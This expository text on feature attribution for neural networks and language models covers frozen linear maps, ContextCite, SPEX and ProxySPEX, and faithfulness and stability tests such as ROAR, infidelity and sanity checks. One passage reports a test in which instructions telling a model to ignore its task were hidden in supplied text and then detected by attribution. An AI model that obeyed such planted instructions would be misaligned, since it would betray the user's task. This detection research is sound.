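A ReLU neuron also has the form $A(x)\,x$, with a gate of 1 or 0. That gate is constant throughout a linear region, so freezing it doesn't change the output within that region. Swish gates and attention weights change with the input, so a frozen map can be wrong after even a small change in the input.

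A very small attention step shows this. Suppose two tokens have single-number embeddings $x_1$ and $x_2$, and each number also serves as its token's attention score before the softmax. At (1, 0), the attention weights are 0.731 and 0.269, so the output is 0.731. The frozen map is $0.731x_1 + 0.269x_2$. The table compares it with the usual linear approximation based on the gradient at (1, 0):

| Input | Actual output | Frozen map | Gradient approximation |
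| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| (1.1, 0) | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| (2, 0) | 1.762 | 1.462 | 1.659 |

The frozen map leaves out the increase in attention to the first token when $x_1$ rises. Its weights therefore differ from the network's slopes, which are 0.928 and 0.072, so the map can't be used to answer the small-move question. It can't be used to answer the removal question either, because it gives the second token a contribution of 0.269 × 0 = 0, while deleting that token would put all the attention on the first and raise the output to 1.

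Golden calls the map "pointwise linear" for this reason, and says the matrices will be extremely different even a short distance away. He argues that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens and nobody needs to explore the space between them. That is a fair reply to worries about tiny changes, but replacing one word with another moves the input a long way, and the map isn't reliable there either.

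### What the small error proves

For Qwen 3 14B, the frozen map reproduced the output embedding with a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in double precision. Multiplying the ordinary gradient matrices by the same embeddings gave results far from the output. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), reports errors of about $10^{-6}$ in single precision and $10^{-3}$ in half precision, so the remaining error is probably due to rounding.

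The small error confirms that the algebra and the code are correct, but it's weak evidence that the map explains the prediction, because many other matrices reproduce the output at one input. For a single token with embedding $x$ and output $y$, the matrix $y x^{T} / (x \cdot x)$ does so exactly and can be computed without the network's weights.

Even a map that follows the network's own operations depends on which parts one freezes. For example, $\text{Swish}(x_1) \cdot x_2$, a minimal SwiGLU, outputs 5.28 at (2, 3). For SwiGLU, Golden freezes the Swish factor, which attributes the whole output to $x_2$. Freezing $\sigma(x_1)$ and $x_2$ instead would attribute it all to $x_1$ and reconstruct the output just as exactly.

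Freezing attention has a similar effect. If a word in a question matters only because it directs attention to a particular sentence, the explanation credits the sentence instead of the word.

The matrices are also large. Llama 3.2 3B has embeddings of length 3,072, so each token's matrix has about 9.4 million entries. Computing the matrices for eight tokens takes about 10 seconds. Golden summarises each matrix by its singular vectors, the input and output directions along which it acts most strongly, and finds the tokens closest to them. Given the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The leading output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "first", and the input directions to "bridge" and "Marin", along with tokens that had no clear connection to the sentence.

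In a more demanding test, he took the matrices from a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and applied them while the model processed other text. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, which suggests that the matrices carry information about the concept. He describes these as pilot results and shows only one example for each of three models.

### Choosing what to remove from a text

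The features of a text can be tokens, words, sentences or whole documents. Smaller features show more detail but need more runs of the model, and a single token often has little meaning. Words work well for explaining a prediction about a short review, and sentences for finding which part of an article a model relied on.

One can remove a feature by deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder. A mask token worked well for BERT and RoBERTa in experiments by Hase and colleagues, but those models had been trained to fill in masked tokens. Generative models such as Llama are trained to predict the next token, so they have probably had less training on placeholders. Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves ordinary text, but it can change the meaning of what remains, for example when the next sentence begins with "He" and the deleted one said who he was.

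A classifier outputs a score for a class, but a language model's answer may be several paragraphs long. Running the model again on each altered text would produce different answers, which are hard to compare. The usual solution is to keep the original answer and calculate the probability that the model would produce it from the altered text. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it.

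Long answers have tiny probabilities. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.000027. Methods therefore use a logarithmic scale, and some also average over tokens so that long answers don't get more extreme scores.

This score measures support for the exact wording, so it falls even if removing a sentence only makes the model phrase the same answer differently. One can also score a single statement in the answer, given the part of the answer that precedes it. But if that earlier part already contains the relevant fact, the model may be able to copy it, and the score will then understate the source text's influence.

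### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits a linear surrogate model to find which parts of a supplied text led a language model to make a statement. The paper contrasts this kind of attribution with ordinary citations, which point to passages that support a statement. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, no passage supports the claim, but an attribution should still identify the misread sentence.

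The method works in four steps:

1. Split the supplied text into $d$ sources, normally sentences.
2. Choose a random set of sources to keep, with every set equally likely, and delete the others. Do this $n$ times.
3. For each altered text, calculate the probability $p$ of the original statement and convert it to $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Fit a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the size of its weights. Each source's weight is its score.

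If $v_k$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which sources the $k$-th altered text keeps, and $y_k$ is the converted probability, the fit solves

$$\min_{w,\, b} \; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big( y_k - b - w \cdot v_k \big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

Unlike LIME, ContextCite doesn't give more weight to altered texts that are close to the original. The penalty sets most sources' weights to zero, so ContextCite can use fewer altered texts than there are sources. In one example, 32 altered texts were enough for an article of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect on the answer, and deleting both lowered the score by about the sum of their separate effects.

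Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Two datasets contained questions, and the third contained news articles to summarise. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The researchers measured how far a statement's log-probability fell when they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also measured how well the scores predicted the ranking of the statement's probabilities after random deletions.

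With 32 altered texts, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning, and deleting each sentence in turn, and it improved further with up to 256. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so they aren't a dependable substitute.

These measurements favour ContextCite because they use the same kind of deletion that it uses to fit its surrogate. An experiment with planted instructions is more independent, because the researchers knew what had caused the answer. They hid instructions in the supplied material for the model to ignore its task, and ContextCite gave these instructions the highest score more than 95% of the time.

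The attributions also had practical uses. Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it saw only the highest-scoring sentences instead of the whole text. Its answers improved when it answered again using only those sentences.

A linear surrogate is less suitable when sources interact. If two sentences state the same fact, the surrogate divides the credit between them, as at B, without showing that either sentence alone would be enough.

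### Finding interactions with SPEX

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) includes such interactions in the surrogate. The paper gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately credit both "never" and "fails" with the positive sentiment, although it comes from their combination.

SPEX uses a Fourier transform, which assigns a coefficient to every set of features. If $u(S)$ is the output when the features in $S$ remain, the coefficient of a set $T$ is

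$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^d} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, u(S), \qquad u(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

where $|S \cap T|$ is the number of features that the two sets share. At B, the coefficient of the empty set is 0.75, and those of $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$ are each −0.25. Together they reproduce all four outputs. Without the pair's coefficient, they give the equally weighted linear fit.

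There are $2^d$ coefficients, but only a few are usually large. SPEX finds them without checking every set:

1. It chooses masks in structured groups, so that combining the outputs gives sums of coefficients. Many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the measurements after switching certain features from kept to removed or the reverse. This changes a coefficient's sign if an odd number of the features in its set were switched.
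3. It works out from the pattern of signs which set the coefficient belongs to. The switches follow an error-correcting code, so a few wrong signs don't prevent this.
4. It uses the coefficients it has found to update the sums and looks for more.

The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so 1,000 features need only about 50% more runs than 100 features. But 100 features already need about 20,000 runs.

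The experiments used DistilBERT for film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B for questions about longer texts. Kang and colleagues checked each surrogate on 10,000 new random masks and measured how much of the variation in the model's output it explained. On long inputs, SPEX did up to about 20% better than methods that score features separately. In a test of plausibility on one set of questions, it also recovered more of the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer than other interaction methods did.

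### ProxySPEX

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs about tenfold. They noticed that when a large set of features has a large coefficient, the sets left after removing one feature usually do too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, this was true of more than 80% of these smaller sets.

Their method runs the language model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees, a collection of small decision trees, to predict the outputs. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tasks. The trees are cheap to run, so most of the cost is in the language model:

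| Method | Features in the main language experiments | Removal | Runs per explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ContextCite | sentences | deletion | 32 to 256 |
| SPEX | words or sentences | mask token | about 20,000 for 100 features |
| ProxySPEX | words or sentences | mask token | about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features |

With the same settings, a 512-word review would require about 9,200 to 36,900 runs of the model, so ProxySPEX can still take a lot of computation.

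Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews, two sets of questions and captioned pictures, using DistilBERT, two Llama models with 8 billion parameters and the image-and-text model CLIP. On 1,000 new masks per example, it predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than a lasso. The lasso stopped improving as the number of training masks grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving. This is good evidence that interactions matter in these models, since more data didn't make up for the lasso leaving them out.

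The trees do worse when features matter only in combination. If removing either "never" or "fails" alone reversed the sentiment of the review, and removing both restored it, each word's average effect would be zero. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, so starting with either word would not improve its fit.

A list of interactions is also harder to read than a list of scores. Butler and colleagues acknowledge this and call for better ways to display interactions.

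### A puzzle for GPT-4o mini

Kang and colleagues also explained an answer from GPT-4o mini, whose weights are not public. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, then asked the model whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

Shapley values showed that both occurrences of "trolley" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but it rests on one prompt. Rewriting the puzzle without the familiar words would test this directly.

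GPT-4o mini was the only closed model in these studies. The other language models in the main ContextCite, SPEX and ProxySPEX experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and all date from 2024 or earlier. The results don't show how many runs a leading model of 2026 would need, or whether a few interactions would explain its answers equally well.

One could also ask a model why it gave its answer. Kang and colleagues object that the reply is another output of the same model, with the same limitations. Perturbation can partly check the reply. If it attributes the answer to a particular sentence in the input, one can delete that sentence and see whether the answer becomes less likely. A large drop in the answer's probability would support the reply, but the reply could be right even without a drop, because another sentence may have been enough to produce the same answer.

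## How is faithfulness tested, and what do the tests show?

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has an independent record of what a network used to make a prediction, so researchers test explanations indirectly. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations without human subjects and sorted their measures into 41 groups. They found no consensus on which to use.

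### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring features first and rewards an early fall in the output. One common summary is the average fall. If $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring features, $L$ is the number of steps, and $u(S)$ is again the output when only the features in $S$ keep their values, the average is

$$\frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big[ u(D) - u(D \setminus T_k) \big]$$

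An insertion test starts with everything removed, restores the features in the same order, and rewards an early rise.

The two tests reward different things. Take the small network $g$ at B = (1, 1), add a third feature that the network ignores, and let removal mean setting a feature to 0:

| Order of features | Outputs during deletion | Outputs during insertion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
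| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The deletion score is best only when both useful features rank ahead of the ignored feature, $x_3$. The insertion score is best whenever a useful feature ranks first, because one is enough to bring the output to 1. An explanation that ranks $x_3$ between the two useful features therefore gets the best insertion score, but its deletion score is as poor as if it had ranked $x_3$ first.

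Both tests use only the order of the scores. Scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (100, 99, 0) give the same order and the same curves, so these tests can't show whether the sizes of the scores are right.

Both also rely on the network's outputs for badly damaged inputs, so the off-distribution objection applies to them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, so most of the original fall came from the network's unfamiliarity with such pictures.

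### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues concluded that a fair test has to retrain the network. Their procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-scoring share of pixels, such as 10% or 90%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
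4. Repeat the training five times and average.

When the top-scoring pixels are replaced, lower accuracy is supposed to indicate a better explanation. The opposite test keeps those pixels and replaces the rest, so higher accuracy is better. Testing 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs required 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each.

The ImageNet results surprised people at the time:

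| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy with top 90% removed (lower is better) | Accuracy with only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% |

In the removal test, three popular methods did worse than random. VarGrad, which adds noise to the image 15 times and takes the variance of the resulting gradients, did far better than all three.

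The results in the other column are nearly reversed. The three popular methods beat random, and VarGrad does ten points worse than random. Hooker and colleagues set the keeping test aside because most methods scored within a narrow range on it, and they didn't discuss this reversal. A likely reason is the shape of the maps. Hooker and colleagues observed that VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the popular methods removed pixels scattered across the picture. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but it can't recover an object that is entirely gone. By the same logic, keeping one compact patch may preserve less of a picture than keeping the same number of scattered pixels.

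A later experiment that included a perturbation method supports this reading. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values), accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Extremal perturbations and the gradient-based method GradCAM did best, slightly ahead of the paper's own method. When the researchers smoothed their own maps, the difference disappeared. So ROAR partly measures smoothness, and extremal perturbations are smooth by design.

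Occlusion has also done well. *GANMEX* (2020) ran a version of ROAR on pairs of classes, and occlusion with replacements from the paper's own image generator had the best overall result. The paper also notes that ROAR measures retrained networks instead of the one that needed explaining, which is probably ROAR's most basic limitation. The test therefore gives more information about which features in the dataset are informative than about which ones a particular network used.

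### Where the poor scores came from

Suppose two columns of a table are identical and a network uses only the first. A faithful explanation gives the first column all the credit. ROAR removes that column and trains a new network, which learns to use the second. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the faithful explanation gets a bad score.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that ROAR rests on the unrealistic assumption that an explanation will find every feature relevant to the task, even though an attribution can only reflect what the network learned to use.

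They also found a more specific problem with negative scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so it removes those with large negative scores last, even though they are often highly informative. Suppose a certain stroke appears in 60 images of a 1 and 40 images of a 7, and the network counts it as evidence for 1 and against 7. ROAR deletes the stroke from the 1s, where its score is positive, and leaves it in the 7s, where its score is negative. The share of images with the stroke that are 7s rises from 40% to 100%, so the class is easier for the retrained network to predict. Cai and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the stroke's information about the class increases in this way.

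A feature can raise a class's logit and still get a negative score if the explanation scores probabilities. Suppose fur raises the logit for "wolf" by 0.5 and the logit for the only other class, "dog", by 1. Fur then multiplies the odds of "wolf" by $e^{0.5}/e^{1} \approx 0.61$, so it gets a negative score for "wolf". With more classes, fur lowers the probability of "wolf" whenever $e^{\text{rise in the wolf logit}}$ is smaller than the average of $e^{\text{rise}}$ over the other classes, weighted by their probabilities without fur.

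There are two simple remedies. One is to rank features by the size of their scores and ignore the signs. Hooker and colleagues had already noticed that squaring the scores, which has the same effect, lifted the popular methods slightly above random. The other is to keep the top-scoring features instead of removing them. The extended version of the 2026 paper gives the accuracies after retraining with 90% of the pixels replaced:

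| Dataset | Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | top 90% removed (lower is better) | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST | top 10% kept (higher is better) | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | top 90% removed | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | top 10% kept | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| STL-10 | top 90% removed | 60.2% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
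| STL-10 | top 10% kept | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.7% | 72.0% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image. On MNIST, integrated gradients came last in the removal test and first in the keeping test. The pixels at either end of its ranking were far more informative than a random tenth of the pixels, as one would expect if large negative scores also mark informative pixels.

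The keeping test also has a weakness. Each explanation is computed for a particular class, so the choice of pixels can reveal the class even if the pixels themselves don't. If a map kept a different corner of the picture for each predicted class, the retrained network could identify the class from the position of the visible corner, and the map would score very well without explaining the prediction.

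Cai and colleagues reduce this freedom by retraining only the network's last layer, on a tenth of the data for a tenth of the epochs. This keeps the tested network closer to the original and takes about 100 times less computation than full retraining. They then measure the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the top-scoring features and one for removing the features with the largest scores of either sign. On ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 21.5 for ResNet50 but only 3.3 for SwinT, a vision transformer, where its curves were almost the same as random ones.

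They blame the method for this failure, not the test. One of their suggested causes is that opposing effects cancel. For $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives both features 0, because the output is 0 all along the line from (0, 0), yet removing either feature raises the output to 1. This suggestion is reasonable, but the failure should still count at least a little against the test, because part of their case for the new tests was that the tests rank integrated gradients first, as theory predicts. They tested only gradient-based methods, so it isn't known how occlusion, LIME or RISE would do.

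### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. An attribution $\phi$ implies a prediction about what will happen if the input changes by a given amount. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I} \Big[ \big( I \cdot \phi - [\, f(x) - f(x - I) \,] \big)^2 \Big]$$

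Here $I$ is a random change that the tester draws from a distribution of their choice and subtracts from the input. Lower scores are better.

At B, both features equal 1, so removing one means subtracting 1 from it. Suppose the tester removes the first feature, the second feature or both, with equal chance. The output falls by 0, 0 and 1 respectively. An attribution of $(a, b)$ predicts falls of $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, so its infidelity is

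$$\frac{a^2 + b^2 + (a + b - 1)^2}{3}$$

The Shapley values (0.5, 0.5) score 1/6, and the occlusion scores (0, 0) score 1/3. The best possible pair, (1/3, 1/3), still scores 1/9 because no pair of numbers can predict all three falls exactly.

Now suppose the tester adds a little noise to each feature instead, too little to leave B's linear region. The output never changes, so (0, 0) is exactly right and scores 0. Other choices of perturbation give other winners (in the last row, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the independent noise added to each feature):

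| Perturbation at B | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1/3, 1/3) | Best attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove one feature, chosen at random | 1/4 | 0 | 1/9 | (0, 0) |
| Remove both | 0 | 1 | 1/9 | any pair that adds up to 1 |
| Remove the first, the second or both | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/9 | (1/3, 1/3) |
| Add small noise | $\sigma^2/2$ | 0 | $2\sigma^2/9$ | (0, 0) |

The network, the input and the formula are the same in every row, so the choice of perturbation alone decides the ranking.

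Yeh and colleagues prove that this is general. The attribution with the lowest infidelity is the gradient when single features change by tiny amounts, occlusion when features are removed one at a time, and the Shapley values when random groups are removed with KernelSHAP's weights (in the last two cases, after multiplying the attribution by the input). They present this as a strength because one formula unifies many methods and can suggest new ones. It also means we can't use infidelity to choose the best method until we decide which changes to the input matter.

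For any given set of perturbations, the best-scoring explanation is a linear surrogate model, fitted by least squares and required to match the network exactly at the original input. Anyone who knows how the tester will draw the perturbations can therefore fit an explanation that gets the best score.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation that describes what a network learned should change if the learned weights are destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and comparing the attributions before and after. They randomized all the weights at once, one layer at a time, and cumulatively from the output layer back towards the input. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, they compared the maps by rank correlation, structural similarity, and the correlation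 between histograms of the maps' edges. A companion test trains a second network on shuffled labels and checks that its maps also differ from the original network's.

The best-known method to fail this test is guided backpropagation, which passes slopes back through the network but discards the negative ones at each ReLU. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes how the method's map stays much the same throughout the cascade, even when no trained weights are left. The plain gradient changes a lot, so the local linear model, whose weights are that gradient, can hardly fail.

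Passing is only weak evidence that a method is faithful, as the textbook also says. A method that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because it would produce a completely different map for every network, but none of the maps would explain the network's predictions.

Failing a sanity check is harder to interpret than it looks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a map for a handwritten 3 from a network trained on randomised data. The map multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, and the 3 is still clearly visible. Its outline comes from the image, because black pixels have the value 0 and so score 0 whatever the weights are. Occluding single pixels with black would leave the same outline, since replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing. Two such maps can therefore look alike even if their scores inside the digit are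 unrelated.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the data. The researchers built images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. The plain gradient also passed, so the researchers saw no reason in these tests to prefer either method.

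### Planting the answer

The two-object images are an example of planted ground truth, where the experimenter designs the task so that the network has to use a known feature. If shapes and digits are paired at random and a network classifies the shape correctly every time, it must be using the shape. A faithful map should then highlight the shape, so researchers can check the map without judging whether it looks sensible.

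Perturbation methods have done well on tests like this when the planted feature was easy to isolate, as when ContextCite found hidden instructions. However, the known answer is usually coarse. The experimenter knows that the network used the shape, but not how much each of its edges mattered. A method that succeeds on two well-separated objects may also fail on ordinary photographs, where evidence overlaps.

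It is also easy to plant an answer in the data and assume that the network shares it. Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only the first four carried information about the label:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0$$

Here $a$ and $d$ are fixed lists of 16 numbers, and every entry of $a$ after the fourth is zero. The signal $z$ and the noise $\eta$ are single random numbers for each example, while $\epsilon$ adds separate noise to each feature. They fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would if the order were good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features had been removed and only informative ones were left to remove. They took this as evidence that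 deletion without retraining is misleading.

The same result can also be read as evidence that the original model depends on the twelve uninformative features. They all contain the noise $\eta$, which also contaminates the four informative ones. A linear model can use the twelve to cancel that noise, just as subtracting $\eta$ from $z + \eta$ leaves $z$, and least squares will in general give them non-zero weights for this purpose. The fall in accuracy without retraining then at least partly reflects the model's real dependence on them. The retrained model stays accurate without them because it can cancel the noise using the remaining four. The planted answer correctly identifies which features are informative in the data, but the original model also uses others.

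### The circularity objection

Tests that remove features need a rule for what replaces them, and so do the methods they evaluate. A deletion test that paints pixels grey favours explanations computed the same way. FIDO and ContextCite both had this kind of advantage in their own tests. The proofs about infidelity show the extreme case, in which each method is optimal under its own perturbation.

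Cai and colleagues reply that the test should replace features with the same baseline values the attribution method used. Most attributions are relative to a baseline, so a score computed against black describes the effect of turning pixels black. At B, for example, a test that replaced features with 0.5 would count the Shapley values computed with 0 as wrong, although they are correct for a baseline of 0.

 

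A matched test can check whether a method worked as intended, for example whether it drew enough samples or found a good mask. It can't show that replacing pixels with black was better than blurring them, or fairly compare two methods that use different replacements.

Retraining the network on inputs with replaced features is another way to avoid testing it on unfamiliar inputs, but it tests a different network. Tests that plant a known answer in the data or randomize the network's weights don't need to replace features, but their results are less detailed.

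People can also optimise for the test. Wang and Wang (2024), cited by Cai and colleagues, show that one can search directly for the removal order that changes the prediction most. Such an order gets an excellent deletion score, but it may reflect the network's odd behaviour on damaged inputs more than how it reached the original prediction.

### How far the tests disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three well-known tests can each give the best score to a different explanation of the same output. The first is infidelity, computed by removing single features. The second is sufficiency, the fall in the output when only the two highest-scoring features remain (lower is better). The third is comprehensiveness, the fall when those two features are removed (higher is better).

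One example is a function of four features with an output of 20. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

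The first attribution gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone, yet it comes last on both of the other tests. Its top two features produce an output of only 1 by themselves, while the other two produce 6. Adding a feature never lowers the function's output, so the function isn't especially strange. But it was built to show this reversal, so it shows that such reversals are possible, not how common they are in trained networks.

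The retraining results suggest that they do happen in practice. With the same photographs and the same type of network, VarGrad was far better than random when the top pixels were removed and clearly worse when they were kept. Shanklin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tomsett and others (2020), which found that different measures of saliency maps don't capture the same notion of fidelity, and a 2025 study that judged some measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

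Shanklin and colleagues attribute some of this disagreement to differences between the tests rather than to measurement error. They rewrite eight tests in a common form and find that the tests differ in which altered inputs they compare, what response counts as favourable, and how they combine the results. In their view, calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what the explanation is supposed to mean. A list of features could mean that the decision depended on them or that they would have been enough to produce it, and either can be true without the other.

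Their main example is credit decisions. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are then 2 each for short history and high credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

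The notice divides the total faithfully but is a poor guide to what the applicant should check first. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it would fail if the penalty of 4 applied when either factor was bad, because correcting only one would then change nothing, as at B, and the notice would leave out both.

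## How stable are the explanations?

A bank that explains the same rejection twice may get two different lists of reasons. The list can change because the method drew different random masks, someone chose different settings, or the applicant's data changed slightly. Only the change in data can affect how the network itself processes the application.

### Different random masks

LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP normally run the network on a random selection of masks. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) cites two studies, from 2019 and 2021, in which LIME gave inconsistent explanations in repeated runs.

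The network's output for a given mask never varies, so all of this noise comes from the choice of masks. For a linear fit with equal weights, it depends on how badly the surrogate fits. Suppose each mask keeps a feature with probability one half, and $s$ is the surrogate's typical error. With $n$ masks, and $n$ much larger than the number of features, the standard error of each slope is about

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

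At B = (1, 1), the surrogate for the small network $g$ is off by 0.25 on every mask, so with 100 masks each coefficient has a standard error of 0.05. At A = (0.4, 0.3), a linear model fits perfectly, and any sample with enough different masks gives exactly the coefficients (0.4, 0.3). Large differences between runs can therefore be a sign that the surrogate leaves out interactions.

On a photograph, this noise mostly affects the middle of the ranking. If the surrogate is typically off by 0.1 and LIME uses 1,000 masks, each slope has a standard error of about 0.006. Two superpixels with slopes of 0.010 and 0.005 would swap places in about 29% of runs if their errors are independent. A superpixel with a slope of 0.2 would stay ahead of both. Halving the standard error takes four times as many masks.

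Some of the noise is avoidable. RISE divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel instead of the actual number. At B, every mask that keeps $x_1$ gives an output of 1, but with 4,000 masks the score of $x_1$ still has a standard error of 0.016. Dividing by the actual number would give exactly 1. For KernelSHAP at B, the score of $x_1$ is the share of the sampled single-feature masks that keep it. Pairing every sampled mask with its complement would always give the correct score of 0.5.

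Fixing the random seed makes an explanation repeatable but no more accurate, since the error from that particular sample is still there.

### Different settings

The number of masks affects only the noise, while the kernel width and patch size change what the method estimates. Two users who choose different kernel widths or patch sizes can therefore get different explanations, however many masks they draw.

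LIME's kernel width $\sigma$ shows how large the effect can be. If LIME uses the ordinary distance between masks, removing one feature multiplies a mask's weight by $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$. With every mask included, the slopes at B are:

| Kernel width $\sigma$ | Slope of each feature at B |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| equal weights | 0.50 |

Patch size can reverse a ranking. Take a row of 12 pixels, all equal to 1, and a network that outputs $\min(1, x_4 + x_5) + 0.5\,x_9$. Occlude it with overlapping patches of zeros, and score each pixel by the average over the patches that cover it:

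| Patch width | Score of pixels 4 and 5 | Score of pixel 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Pixel 9 ranks first with the narrowest patch but below pixels 4 and 5 with the widest. A user who tries all three widths can see which conclusions depend on the width, though none of the three is the correct one.

Explanations of real networks can be just as sensitive, as Jain and colleagues found when they changed only LIME's fill colour.

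### A small step across a boundary

Researchers use two closely related measures of how much an explanation changes when the input does. Let $\phi(x)$ be the attribution for input $x$. Yeh and colleagues define maximum sensitivity as the largest change in the attribution within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change by the distance moved. Their local Lipschitz estimate is

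$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|}{\|y - x\|}$$

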